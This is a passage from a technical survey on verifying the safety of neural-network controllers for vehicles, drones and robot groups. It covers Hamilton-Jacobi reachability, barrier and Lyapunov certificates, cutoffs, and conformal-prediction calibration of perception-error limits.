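The first test used an aircraft that follows a runway's centreline by camera, a task like the one Katz and colleagues studied. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft starts on the centreline at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of it for 20 s. RoVer-CoRe proved that it does so as long as the network's errors stay within set limits, which covered 99.68 percent of the errors measured on test images from a flight simulator. Each calculation took at most 2 s on a graphics processor.

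As with the drone formation, the proof covers a run only if every estimate in that run stays within the limits. The share of runs it covers may therefore be much smaller than the share of single images it covers.

At a coverage of 99.7 percent, the original controller was no longer safe, but controllers with different gains were. Because the calculation was exact for this controller, it also identified the errors that cause a failure. One controller reacted too strongly to its estimated position and steered off the runway when the estimate was wrong. Another relied too heavily on its estimated heading, so it appeared to be aligned while it drifted to the side.

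In the second test, a rover moves among obstacles in the dark. Its position error grows by up to 0.1 m per second in each direction until it switches on its headlights. A neural network steers the rover by imitating a controller that plans several steps ahead. Bounding the network's commands took about 30 minutes, and computing the values took 20 s. The dangerous set was always larger for the network than for the original controller, partly because the imitation is imperfect and partly because the bounds are loose. RoVer-CoRe then computed, for each state, how long the rover can safely drive without light.

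For comparison, the researchers ran 10,000 simulations of the original controller from each grid point, with random errors. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states that RoVer-CoRe found, because random errors rarely combine in the worst way.

RoVer-CoRe was also compared with NNV, a tool that propagates sets of states through the system, on a simpler rover problem with one obstacle and a fixed error limit. NNV's dangerous set was 1.9 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's for a horizon of 0.5 s and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 s. The gap grew because NNV put a box around its sets after every step. Without the boxes, NNV's set was still about twice as large as RoVer-CoRe's at 1 s, and longer horizons became intractable. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 CPU cores, and RoVer-CoRe took about 27 s on a GPU.

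### Why a grid cannot hold a group

All the RoVer-CoRe tests involved a single vehicle. The values are stored on a grid, and with 100 points per variable, each additional state variable makes the grid 100 times larger. Three variables need a million points. Five followers in the line of vehicles, with one variable each, need 10 billion points, or about 40 gigabytes at four bytes per point. A sixth follower raises this to about 4 terabytes. Three vehicles with two position coordinates and a heading each have nine variables and would need 10¹⁸ points.

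*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) puts the practical limit at about five variables. It mentions attempts with seven, but their grids were so coarse that numerical errors built up quickly.

Relative coordinates reduce the nine variables to six, or the six variables of a pair to three, if the motion depends only on relative positions and headings. A network that steers towards a goal doesn't meet this condition, because its commands also depend on its position on the map. An analyst could still use relative coordinates by bounding the network's commands over all map positions, but this would add the same kind of conservatism as ReBAR's free states.

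Dividing the group into pairs is less straightforward in the standard game than in ReBAR. A vehicle between two others on a narrow road may be able to avoid either one but not both. Chen, Shih and Tomlin (2016), in *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming*, therefore use an optimisation program to decide which vehicle avoids which. Each vehicle can reliably avoid one other, and only one vehicle in each pair needs to avoid the other. Three vehicles form three pairs, so vehicle 1 can avoid 2, 2 can avoid 3, and 3 can avoid 1. Chen and colleagues prove that this keeps three vehicles safe if each starts outside the danger set for the vehicle it must avoid. Four vehicles form six pairs, so they cannot cover every pair if all six are in conflict at once.

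*Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets* (2021) proposes dividing a larger group into teams, so that a guarantee for a few vehicles can extend to any number. ReBAR does not face this difficulty because its networks are fixed. Each agent gives one command however many neighbours it has, and the analyst only checks where that command leads.

### Neural networks in place of the grid

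*DeepReach* replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns a value. Training penalises the network wherever its values violate the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, so it needs no examples of correct values. Bansal and Tomlin applied this method to three vehicles with nine state variables. The computed set included dangerous states that the three pairwise sets miss, because the danger arises only when all three vehicles interact.

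Later methods handle more variables. Feng and colleagues report tests with up to 80, though their only multi-vehicle test involves two vehicles in a narrow passage. Their method compares the values that follow from the largest and smallest possible commands, so it does not need the value function's slope, which networks often represent poorly. *NeHMO* (2025) learns values for pairs of robot arms and uses them to plan the motion of larger groups.

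If a learned value is too low, the method classifies a safe state as dangerous; if the value is too high, the method classifies a dangerous state as safe, and the result is unsound. *DeepReach* penalises both errors equally. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) changes the training so that the network tends to underestimate the value. In the three-vehicle problem, the inequalities that would guarantee a value no higher than the true one failed at 49 percent of sampled points for *DeepReach* and at 3 percent for *ConDR*.

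Givens and colleagues then used the values as a filter that overrides a simple controller in states classified as dangerous. The three vehicles collided in 15.5 percent of simulated runs without a filter, 12.6 percent with *DeepReach* and 4.2 percent with ConDR. Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, because nobody had verified that the starting states were safe.

The remaining 3 percent prevents a proof. Givens and colleagues show that if the violation is at most δ everywhere, raising the danger threshold from 0 to δ times the horizon makes the set sound. But they can only estimate δ from samples, and their estimate covers 99 percent of the sampled region with 99.9 percent confidence. They state that this is not a formal certificate. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) instead formally bounds the error of a learned value function, which allows sound sets in both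 directions.

Most of these methods compute the best commands for agents that know the true state, so they do not verify networks that already control a group with imperfect sensors. ReBAR verifies such networks, but only for linear dynamics. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* computes backward sets for nonlinear dynamics by enclosing each nonlinear function between piecewise linear bounds, which a mixed-integer program can handle. It also combines backward analysis with forward analysis. If the states reachable from the start after ten steps do not overlap the states that may lead to a collision ten steps later, no run can collide at step 20. FABRIC handles one system with one controller, and no published work appears to have extended it or RoVer-CoRe to several agents that react to one another.

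## Certificates for unlimited time and any number of agents

Reachable sets computed for 50 steps do not cover step 51, and a proof for five vehicles does not cover a line of six. Extending the horizon helps only until over-approximation in the computed sets makes the check inconclusive.

A forward computation over finitely many steps sometimes covers all later steps too. This happens when the set for one step lies inside the set for an earlier step, because all later states then lie in sets that the analyst has already checked. In the taxiing aircraft example of Katz and colleagues, the sets stopped changing, so the result held for all time. More generally, a set of states is invariant if no run that starts in it can leave it. An invariant set that contains every allowed start and no unsafe state proves safety for all time. For follower 1, the band from −0.2 m to 0.2 m is invariant.

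An invariant is worth seeking when the machines run indefinitely, when the computed reachable sets keep growing although simulated runs settle, or when agents join and leave during operation. A finite-horizon analysis suits a manoeuvre that ends, such as a landing. It may also be the only option if no invariant exists, for example because a drone's position estimate drifts without limit.

### Barrier functions and perception error

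A barrier function h describes an invariant set through a single number for each state. With time in steps, it has to meet three conditions for some constant λ between 0 and 1:

- h(x) ≥ 0 in every allowed starting state;
- h(x) < 0 in every unsafe state;
- h(x′) ≥ (1 − λ)h(x) whenever h(x) ≥ 0.

The last condition lets h shrink by at most a fraction λ per step, so it can approach zero but never become negative. The system therefore never enters an unsafe state, and the proof doesn't require any reachable sets.

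Suppose that two robots face each other on a straight track and collide if the distance D between them falls below 1 m. Robot i advances by uᵢ per step, so D′ = D − u₁ − u₂. With h = D − 1 and λ = 0.8, the last condition becomes

u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0.8h.

Neither robot knows the other's command, but the condition holds if each advances by at most 0.4h. If they start 5 m apart, h starts at 4 m and is at least 0.8, 0.16 and 0.032 m after one, two and three steps, and the robots never collide. If each robot used the whole allowance of 0.8h, they would collide in the first step.

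If each robot can misjudge D by up to 0.2 m, both may perceive h as 0.3 m when it is really 0.1 m, and each may then advance by 0.12 m. Together they close 0.24 m and collide.

The correction follows from the Lipschitz constant L of h, the most that h can change per unit of distance between two states. If the perceived state x̂ is within ε of the true state x, then

h(x) ≥ h(x̂) − Lε.

An agent can therefore be sure that h is not negative only if it perceives a value of at least Lε. For the robots, L is 1, so each should subtract 0.2 m from the perceived margin before applying the rule, and stop if nothing is left. It then never advances by more than 0.4 times the true margin. However, the robots may stop up to 0.4 m early if both readings are 0.2 m too low. In systems where the effect of a command on h also depends on the state, an agent must check the last condition for every state within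 ε of its estimate, which can require a larger margin.

If the controller is already fixed, the analyst can put the margin into the proof instead. Let a perception error of size ε shift the next state by at most Bε. The conditions then hold with the error if perfect perception gives

h(x′) ≥ (1 − λ)h(x) + LBε.

For follower 1, h = 1 − |g₁|. Under perfect perception, its gap error halves at each step, so h(x′) = 0.5 + 0.5h(x). With λ = 0.5, this leaves a margin of 0.5 m. Since L is 1 and B is 0.5, a perception error of 0.2 m reduces the margin by 0.1 m, and the proof would hold for errors of up to 1 m. For a neural controller, B depends on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is another reason to train smooth networks.

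In a group, h usually depends on several neighbours. If an agent misjudges each of n neighbours by up to ε, the combined error can reach √n · ε, so the margin is four times as large with 16 neighbours as with one.

### One barrier function for each agent

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, give agent i a function hᵢ that depends only on its own state and the states of the neighbours it observes. They use continuous time, so the last condition limits how fast hᵢ may fall. That rate also depends on how the neighbours move, so no agent can guarantee the condition alone. But if every agent meets its condition, no hᵢ ever becomes negative and no two agents come too close. The agents' guarantees are not circular, because each condition concerns only the current state and the motion that follows from it.

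Qin and colleagues train a network for hᵢ together with the controller. The training loss has one term for each of the three conditions, and each term is positive wherever its condition fails or holds by less than 0.01. Another term keeps the commands close to those of a conventional controller that steers towards the goal. The training data come from runs of the current controller, with random commands 5 percent of the time, so the data change as the controller improves. To handle any number of neighbours, the network processes each one separately and keeps only the largest value of each feature across neighbours.

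During operation, an agent can also use hᵢ to correct its controller's commands. If a command violates the condition, the agent adjusts it in small steps until the command satisfies the condition or the agent reaches the step limit.

Qin and colleagues trained with 8 agents and tested with up to 1,024, enlarging the area to keep the density similar. With 1,024 simulated drones, the safety rate was 99.56 percent in a maze and 99.46 percent in a tunnel, compared with 97.41 and 97.27 percent without the corrections. These rates are averages over agents and time, so with the corrections about five of the 1,024 drones were, on average, too close to another. Qin and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee complete safety, because conditions that hold on all training samples may fail in new states.

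Qin and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how often the conditions fail on new runs. The bound applies only if those runs come from the same distribution as the training runs. They argue that this is nearly true once the repeated training has settled, but runs with 1,024 agents may still contain situations that never arise with eight.

### Graph barrier functions

A barrier function that depends on nearby agents can jump when another agent comes into view. If its value h fell from 0.1 to −0.1, the proof would fail even though every agent had met its condition until then. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) introduced a barrier function defined on a graph of neighbouring agents, with a theorem for a given number of agents. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to any number.

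All agents share one function h, whose inputs are an agent's own state and the states of neighbours within a sensing radius R. The definition limits how fast h may fall and requires a neighbour's influence on h to fade smoothly to zero at distance R, so h does not jump when a neighbour enters or leaves that radius. Between these changes, the limit on how fast h may fall keeps it non-negative. Since h is also continuous at each change, it stays non-negative for all time. If a non-negative h for every agent also rules out collisions, the group is safe whatever its size.

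The theorem replaces a claim about any number of agents with a claim about one neighbourhood, but that neighbourhood can be large. In the two-dimensional tests, R is ten times the radius of an agent, which leaves room for almost 90 neighbours without any two touching. How fast h changes also depends on the neighbours' commands, which depend on their own neighbours. Zhang and colleagues call formal verification of their networks "difficult, if not impossible".

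Training needs examples of safe and unsafe states, and a state without a collision is not always safe, because an agent may be moving too fast to stop. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the current controller forward from each state, for 32 steps in most tests. They label the state safe if the whole run is free of collisions and unsafe if the state itself contains a collision, and leave the rest unlabelled. With only 4 steps, the safety rate dropped. The controller learns to imitate the command closest to a goal-seeking controller's that still satisfies the condition on h. *GCBF+* computes this command by solving an optimisation problem for the whole group, but only during training.

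Zhang and colleagues trained with 8 agents and tested with up to 1,024 in an area of fixed size. They define the safety rate as the share of agents that never collide during a run of 4,096 steps, which is stricter than an average over time. This rate remained above 80 percent with more than 1,000 agents, so up to about 200 agents collided at some point. Crowding may matter more than the number of agents. At a sixteenth of the density, more than 98 percent of 1,024 agents reached their goals without a collision, even with 128 obstacles. Six real drones also exchanged positions 32 times without colliding.

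Barrier functions written by hand have weaknesses too. Zhang and colleagues tested one from earlier work that has a safety proof, and its safety rate was just under 100 percent. They suspect that the simulation's time steps caused the shortfall, since the proof assumes that agents adjust their commands continuously.

A barrier function also allows agents to stop forever, as the two robots on the track do. Fewer of Zhang and colleagues' agents reached their goals in the densest tests, probably because they blocked one another. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) concerns certificates for reaching a goal as well as avoiding danger.

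### Input-to-state stability and small gain

Another kind of certificate shows that deviations die out. It uses a Lyapunov function V for each agent, which is zero at the agent's goal and grows with distance from it. Input-to-state stability means that an agent's deviation stays in proportion to the disturbances it receives, including its neighbours' deviations.

Zhang, Xiu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems*, require the following of every agent i:

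if Vᵢ ≥ χ(Vⱼ) for every neighbour j, then Vᵢ falls at a rate of at least αVᵢ.

Here α is positive, and the gain function χ expresses how much of a neighbour's deviation an agent has to tolerate. The small-gain condition is that χ(a) < a for every positive a. Under this condition, the agent with the largest V in the group has a V greater than χ(Vⱼ) for every neighbour j, so its V must decrease. The largest V in the group therefore keeps shrinking, and all agents approach their goals. This argument does not depend on the number of agents.

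This proves stability, but vehicles can still collide on the way to a stable formation. Proving safety also requires a level c such that no state with every Vᵢ ≤ c is unsafe. The largest Vᵢ never grows, so a group that starts with every Vᵢ ≤ c stays safe.

The conditions are local, so a certificate can carry over from a small group to a large one. In a line of trucks that each measure the distance to the trucks in front and behind, all except the first and last have the same kind of surroundings. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the three middle trucks in a line of five share one function and one controller, the functions and controllers for those five trucks also work for any longer line.

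They trained on 5 trucks and on 4 drones, and tested on 100 of each. The tracking error was up to 75 percent lower than with reinforcement learning, but they report no safety rates. They call their functions only candidates because they checked the conditions on a finite number of samples.

The training loss can't show whether the certificate is valid either, because even a perfect certificate would have a positive loss. The loss penalises an agent for meeting the "if" part of the condition as well as for failing the "then" part, and away from the goal, the agent with the largest V always meets the "if" part.

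### From a low training loss to a proof

Even a loss of zero would show only that the certificate's conditions hold at the sampled states. If 30,000 fresh, independent samples contain no violations, then with 95 percent confidence, fewer than about 0.01 percent of states drawn in the same way violate the conditions. But 1,024 agents pass through more than four million individual states in 4,096 steps, so a violation rate of 0.01 percent would mean about 400 violations.

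A proof has to cover every state in the domain. Zhou and colleagues use a neural network verifier to obtain one for the string stability certificates introduced earlier. They train the certificate and the controller, then use the verifier to search the whole domain for a state that violates the conditions. If it finds one, they add 20 slightly altered copies of that state to the training data and train again. The line of vehicles needed two rounds, the drone formation three and an electrical microgrid six.

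Because the real dynamics are often unknown, the verifier works on a learned model of them. Zhou and colleagues therefore require the inequality to hold with a margin of at least L times the model's largest error, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of V. They measure the error on a grid of states and add an allowance for the space between grid points, which requires a known limit on how fast the true dynamics can vary. As in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. There are already five variables for an agent with two state variables, one neighbour with two more, and one disturbance.

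At the goal, without disturbances, the inequality with this margin would require V to be negative at the next step, which is impossible. The check therefore has to leave out a small region around the goal, so it can prove only that the agents come close. A margin for perception error would have the same effect, but agents that misjudge their positions could not be expected to settle exactly at the goal anyway.

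Checking every agent in the group soon became too slow. For ten vehicles the full check took 138 s, but with 50 vehicles, 6 drones or 10 microgrid inverters, training and verification together exceeded the limit of four hours. Zhou and colleagues then checked only one representative of each kind of agent:

| Group | Agents | Verification (s) | Training and verification (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of vehicles | 10 | 41 | 1,108 |
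| Line of vehicles | 50 | 47 | 1,108 |
| Drone formation | 20 | 791 | 1,210 |
| Microgrid | 50 | 614 | 1,051 |

The 50 vehicles and the 50 inverters appear to be the largest groups with a formally verified neural certificate, although newer work such as *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* may have verified larger ones. The size of one agent's neighbourhood limits the method, but the total number of agents matters little because the same representatives could stand for 500 vehicles.

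Checking only representative agents is sound if the agents they stand for have the same dynamics, controller, kind of neighbours, functions and gains, because the inequality to check is then identical. Zhou and colleagues use a stricter formal definition, which requires a rearrangement of the whole group that leaves all connections unchanged. A line in which each vehicle follows the one ahead has no such rearrangement, so the proof for that case has to rely on the local argument that the inequalities are identical.

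Verified agents can also keep their certificates when others join, if their motion does not depend on the newcomers. When five vehicles joined the back of a verified line of five, checking took 61 s instead of 236 s.

In a simulated test with large, slow speed changes, the original controller amplified the changes by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next. The factor was up to 1.12 for a controller trained with the unverified certificates of Zhang and colleagues, and 0.993 for the verified controller. The theory behind the unverified certificates covers stability but not string stability, so the amplification does not contradict it.

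The verified property is not collision avoidance, and the agents read exact states. The inequality also covers only a bounded operating region, so a complete proof must show that the agents stay inside it.

| Certificate | Agents in training | Largest test | Reported result | Verified on the whole domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function for each agent (Qin and colleagues) | 8 | 1,024 | About 99.5 percent safe, averaged over agents and time | No |
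| Graph barrier function (Zhang and colleagues) | 8 | 1,024 | Over 80 percent of agents never collide | No |
| Input-to-state stability (Zhang and colleagues) | 5 trucks or 4 drones | 100 | Tracking error up to 75 percent lower, no safety rate | No |
| String stability (Zhou and colleagues) | Representatives of each kind | 50 | Speed errors do not grow along the line | Yes, through representatives |

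### Cutoffs

Computer scientists have worked longer on proofs for any number of finite-state agents, known as parameterised verification. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) defines a cutoff as a number c such that c agents satisfy the specification if and only if every larger group does. Checking c agents therefore shows whether all larger groups satisfy it.

Suppose identical robots cross a narrow bridge. A robot may enter when its sensor reports the bridge free, but the sensor sometimes misses a robot that is already there. If two robots in a group of 100 collide, they could have made the same moves without the other 98, because the sensor can still report the bridge free when fewer robots are on it. Conversely, any collision between two robots can also happen in a group of 100 while the others wait. The cutoff is therefore 2, meaning that checking two robots for collisions is enough to verify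 any larger group.

A small change to the rule invalidates this argument. Suppose the sensors are perfect, but a robot that sees five others waiting enters even if the bridge is occupied. Two robots never collide, but seven can, with one on the bridge and six in the queue. Cutoffs therefore require identical agents whose interactions do not depend on how many there are.

*Reactive Synthesis* gives a classic result by Emerson and Namjoshi for identical processes that act one at a time and pass a token around a ring. The cutoff is 2 for claims about a single process and larger for other kinds of claim.

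Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the idea to multi-agent systems. The general problem is undecidable, so they define a class of systems, with interleaved actions, in which a cutoff can be established. The specifications can refer to time and to what agents know, for example that whenever a robot stops, it knows it has reached its goal. They apply the technique to a robotic example and build it into MCMAS, an open-source program that checks such systems.

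*Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems (technical report)* (2021) explains that cutoffs work because groups of a fixed, computable size can simulate the behaviour of a group of any size, much as two robots can reproduce a collision from a group of 100. The logic leaves out "at the next step", which makes sense when agents take turns, because extra agents add steps between one robot's moves. According to the report, most cutoff methods need special tuning for each class of systems.

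*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) lists two other common ways to make verification decidable: replacing the system with a simpler finite model, and considering only systems whose states can be ordered so that a larger state can do everything a smaller one can. The paper instead describes whole families of systems with logical formulas, without a cutoff or a finite model.

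These methods do not directly apply to learned controllers with continuous states. The line of vehicles also shows why an analyst has to prove a cutoff rather than guess it from successful checks. By the exact limits, follower 8 is the first that can leave the safe band, so the cutoff is eight. An analyst who stopped after seven successful checks would have drawn the wrong conclusion, and no certificate can prove this line safe at every length.

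### What no algorithm can decide, and what the rest costs

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues proved that reachability over unlimited time is undecidable even for a single neural agent. A neural network can add and compare numbers, and the agent's environment can store the results, so together they can simulate a computer program. No algorithm can predict in general what a program will eventually do. A failed search for a certificate therefore does not show that the system is unsafe, because a certificate may exist in a form that the search did not cover.

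Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable for ReLU networks with linear dynamics, but exact methods can still take exponential time. For five vehicles with 30 neurons each, an exact encoding of 50 steps contains 7,500 neurons.

A local certificate condition covers only one step. In a line where each vehicle reacts to the one ahead, it involves the networks of two vehicles and two copies of the certificate network, one for before the step and one for after. If the certificate network also has 30 neurons, the condition involves 120 neurons in total, however long the line is. This makes a certificate easier to check, but finding one that passes is itself NP-hard, according to Zhou and colleagues. In their line of 50 vehicles, training took more than 20 times as long as verification.

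## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

The proofs so far cover every run that a model allows, and many of them require too much computation as the group or its networks grow. An analyst who can run the whole group repeatedly, in a simulator or on a test track, can settle for a weaker claim, such as that a run is safe with a probability of 95 percent. The number of runs this takes does not depend on the number of agents or the size of their networks.

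### What is random

The claim "safe with a probability of 95 percent" is ambiguous until the analyst specifies what varies at random. This may be only the sensor noise, or the starting state as well. In the second case, the probability applies to a randomly drawn start rather than to each start separately. The calibrated limits of Waite and colleagues carry this second kind of guarantee.

The claim must also specify whether it concerns a single reading or a whole run of the group. These two claims about ten vehicles over 50 steps sound alike:

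- For each vehicle and each step, the perception error stays within its limit with a probability of 95 percent.
- With a probability of 95 percent, the perception errors of all vehicles stay within their limits at every step.

Ten vehicles that each take one reading per step take 500 readings in 50 steps. If each reading's error stays within its limit with a probability of at least 95%, an average of up to 25 readings per run may still exceed their limits. A reachability proof for the group needs a stated probability that all 500 errors stay within their limits in the same run, because a single excessive error can invalidate every reachable set computed for later steps.

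The calibration data are random too. If an analyst takes the largest error from 19 runs as the limit, a new run stays within it with a probability of 95 percent, averaged over all the sets of 19 runs the analyst might have collected. But the analyst has only one set, and about one set in 20 gives a limit that covers less than about 85 percent of new runs. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) therefore uses a stricter guarantee that applies to the calibration data actually collected. To be 95 percent confident that the largest observed error covers at least 95 percent of new runs, an analyst needs 59 runs.

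### Ten agents over 50 steps

Suppose the total failure allowance for the ten vehicles is 5 percent. Dividing it equally among 500 readings under the union bound leaves 0.0001 for each. At that level, the rank formula for conformal prediction gives a finite limit only if there are at least 9,999 calibration samples for each vehicle and step. One run of the group supplies one sample for each, so the analyst needs at least 9,999 runs.

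Scoring each run by its largest error, now over all vehicles as well as all steps, reduces this to 19 runs, whose 9,500 readings count as only 19 cases.

A limit that covers every reading in a run must be wider than a limit for one reading. If the camera errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, a limit of 0.10 m covers 95 percent of single readings. Covering all 500 readings in 95 percent of runs takes about 0.19 m, and the union bound gives almost the same figure. But if all the cameras had the same error throughout a run, 0.10 m would cover every reading in 95 percent of runs, while the union bound would still give 0.19 m.

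The worst-case analysis of the line of vehicles assumes that no error exceeds 0.2 m. If calibration shows a 95 percent probability that all errors stay within this limit throughout a run, followers 1 to 7 stay inside the safe band with at least that probability.

If one limit covers the whole group, the worst camera determines the margin for every vehicle. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, reduce this effect when calibrating predictions of drone positions. They divide each error by the largest error found for the same drone and time step in separate data, then calibrate the largest of these ratios.

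The runs must also be independent and include the full group, so pieces of one long drive or tests of single vehicles don't count. If an eleventh vehicle joins, the analyst has to collect new runs.

### Calibrated reachable sets for traffic

Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, developed an early method for a vehicle among others that it does not control. A neural network predicts the neighbours' commands for the next 3 s. The method then takes four steps:

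1. It estimates limits on the prediction error from the network's own measure of uncertainty.
2. It widens or narrows these limits according to how often recent predictions missed.
3. It uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to compute where each neighbour could go with commands inside the limits.
4. It plans a path that avoids those regions.

The adjustment in step 2 does not require exchangeable data. For a target of 5 percent, one miss widens the limits as much as 19 correct predictions narrow them, so in the long run about one prediction in 20 misses. This controls the average miss rate over time but not the rate at any particular moment, so all the misses could occur in the few seconds when several vehicles meet at an intersection.

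To cover N neighbours at once with a total failure probability of p, Muthali and colleagues allow each neighbour a failure probability of

α = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/N).

This formula assumes that the neighbours act independently, given what has happened so far, but over 3 s drivers see one another move and respond. The assumption also gains little. For three neighbours and a total of 5 percent, the formula allows 1.70 percent each, while the union bound allows 1.67 percent without assuming independence. Both apply to one prediction time, so a claim about the whole 3 s would need a further correction.

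On recorded city traffic, the computed regions contained all three nearest neighbours in 96 to 99 percent of cases at each prediction time. The average region grew from 39 m² at 0.5 s ahead to 3,713 m² at 3 s ahead, about half the area of a football pitch. In a planning test with 200 other recorded scenes, the planned vehicle had no collisions and covered 54 percent of the distance to its goal on average. But the other vehicles replayed their recorded motion and did not react to the planned vehicle.

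### When neighbours respond to the new limits

An analyst usually collects calibration data before any agent uses the limits computed from them. Once an agent plans with those limits, it keeps more distance, its neighbours respond by moving differently, and the errors in predicting their motion change. The calibration data then no longer match the runs they are supposed to cover. Binny and Dixit call this an endogenous distribution shift because a change inside the system causes it.

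Let T(q) be the limit that calibration would return if the agents acted on a limit of q. The limit is consistent with the agents' behaviour when T(q) = q. Suppose T(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q, in metres. Calibrating on agents that ignore the limits gives 0.3 m, but agents that act on that limit need 0.45 m, so a single calibration gives too small a limit. Repeating the calibration gives 0.45, 0.525 and 0.5625 m, and the values approach 0.6 m, where T(q) = q.

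The agents' response can also reduce the value they need. If T(q) = 0.9 − 0.5q, the first calibration gives 0.9 m, but the agents then need only 0.45 m. Repeating the calibration gives values that alternate above and below 0.6 m and again approach it.

Binny and Dixit turn this repetition into an algorithm. In each round, they run the group with the current limits, calibrate on the new runs, and move the limits 80 or 90 percent of the way to the calibrated values. They stop when the limits barely change. In their simulations, the agents use model predictive control and predict one another's motion with a neural network.

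The convergence proof uses two constants. One bounds how much the distribution of runs changes when the limits change, and the other bounds how much the calibrated limits change when that distribution changes. The process converges if the product of the constants is below one. In both examples above, the corresponding factor is 0.5. With T(q) = 1.5 − 1.5q, the values would swing back and forth by a larger amount each time. Moving only halfway to each new value would make them converge, but moving partway doesn't help if T rises by 1.5 m for every metre of q.

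Binny and Dixit assume these constants exist but do not measure them. A small change in a limit can make a vehicle pass on the left instead of the right, which changes the whole run. The calibrated limit can also jump. If 4.9 percent of runs have an error of 1 m and the rest have none, the 95 percent limit is zero, but if 5.1 percent of runs have that error, the limit is 1 m.

The simulated vehicles started on a circle, and most headed for the opposite side. In the two-vehicle tests, only one vehicle used the calibrated limits, which its neighbour could exceed in 15 percent of cases. In the three-vehicle tests, every vehicle used the limits, and the allowance was 10 percent. The repeated method split 1,000 calibration runs into four rounds, while the single calibration used them all at once. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 s with no collisions.

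| Agents | Method | Collisions (%) | Limits exceeded (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No limits | 43.0 | – | 57.0 |
| 2 | Single calibration | 0.0 | 0.3 | 90.5 |
| 2 | Repeated calibration | 0.5 | 12.4 | 96.5 |
| 2 | Repeated, with retraining of the predictor | 1.5 | 4.1 | 97.0 |
| 3 | No limits | 35.2 | – | 24.5 |
| 3 | Single calibration | 2.3 | 40.4 | 88.5 |
| 3 | Repeated calibration | 1.0 | 11.0 | 87.5 |
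| 3 | Repeated, with retraining of the predictor | 0.0 | 7.1 | 97.0 |

A single calibration was too conservative with two agents, and some of those runs ended in deadlock. With three agents, it was far too optimistic. Repeated calibration brought the error rate close to the allowed level in both cases, but only the version with retraining also improved the success rate with three agents.

When Binny and Dixit continued past the fourth round without retraining, the limits for three agents started to change again. They conclude that the consistent limit is unstable in this case, so the stopping rule had accepted values that had not settled. The guarantee also applies separately to each of the ten future steps the agents predict. If each limit may fail with 10 percent probability, the union bound gives no assurance that all ten hold in the same run.

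The rounds before convergence can be dangerous. In the two-agent test without retraining, the collision rate was zero after the first calibration, rose to 6.5 percent after the second, and then fell to 2.5 and 0.5 percent.

### A margin for the response

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, November 2025) aims to make every round safe as one agent repeatedly updates its plan among neighbours it does not control. The new limit includes a margin for how much the neighbours' movement may change when the plan changes.

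Let r be the current limit, q the limit calibrated on runs with the current plan, and r′ the next limit. If changing the limit by 1 m can change the neighbours' paths by at most κ metres, the next limit must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

Suppose that r is 2 m, q is 0.8 m and κ is 0.5. Reducing r to 0.8 m would be unsafe, because the change of 1.2 m could increase the errors by 0.6 m. The smallest valid value is 1.2 m, since a reduction of 0.8 m can add at most 0.4 m to the errors. This calculation works for any κ below 1, but the proof that the limits converge requires κ below one third.

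The analyst must know κ, which depends on how strongly the neighbours react. The theoretical bound on their reaction grows with the length of the run, and can grow exponentially. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also allow an estimate from data, but the guarantee then depends on that estimate. Their method also needs a safe limit to start from and a feasible plan in every round. Binny and Dixit's method needs no bound on the neighbours' reaction, but its guarantee covers only the limits on which the process settles.

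In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, the pedestrian stayed within the method's predicted region in at least about 90 percent of runs, as required, while the region shrank. Without the margin for the pedestrian's response to the car, this share fell almost to zero in the early rounds.

A second test used one drone with calibrated limits and five with learned policies. The limit shrank from 8 m to about 1 m within five rounds, and there were no collisions. The methods without the margin had no collisions either, probably because the five drones had trained together to avoid others and hardly changed their behaviour. The convergence proof did not apply with κ at 0.6, but the limit still settled.

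In the drone test, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calibrated a 90 percent error limit for each of the five neighbours, used the largest limit, and stated that safety then holds for all five at once. This guarantees 90 percent coverage only for each neighbour separately. If the errors were independent and equally distributed, all five could stay within the limit in as few as 59 percent of runs. Coverage in the test stayed above 90 percent, partly because a small-sample correction placed each limit near the 99th percentile. Calibrating one limit on the largest of the five errors in each run would have supported the joint claim directly.

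Each round also has a 5 percent chance of misleading calibration data. Over 20 rounds these chances can add up to 100 percent, so a claim about the whole process requires a smaller chance in each round.

### Monitoring a group outside its test conditions

The data can also stop matching for reasons other than the agents' response, such as when a group moves from a simulator to the real world. Zhao and colleagues address this for a monitor that predicts, during operation, whether a group will meet its specification. In their main example, one drone must avoid obstacles, reach its goal, and always be able to relay messages to an observer on the ground through a low-flying drone.

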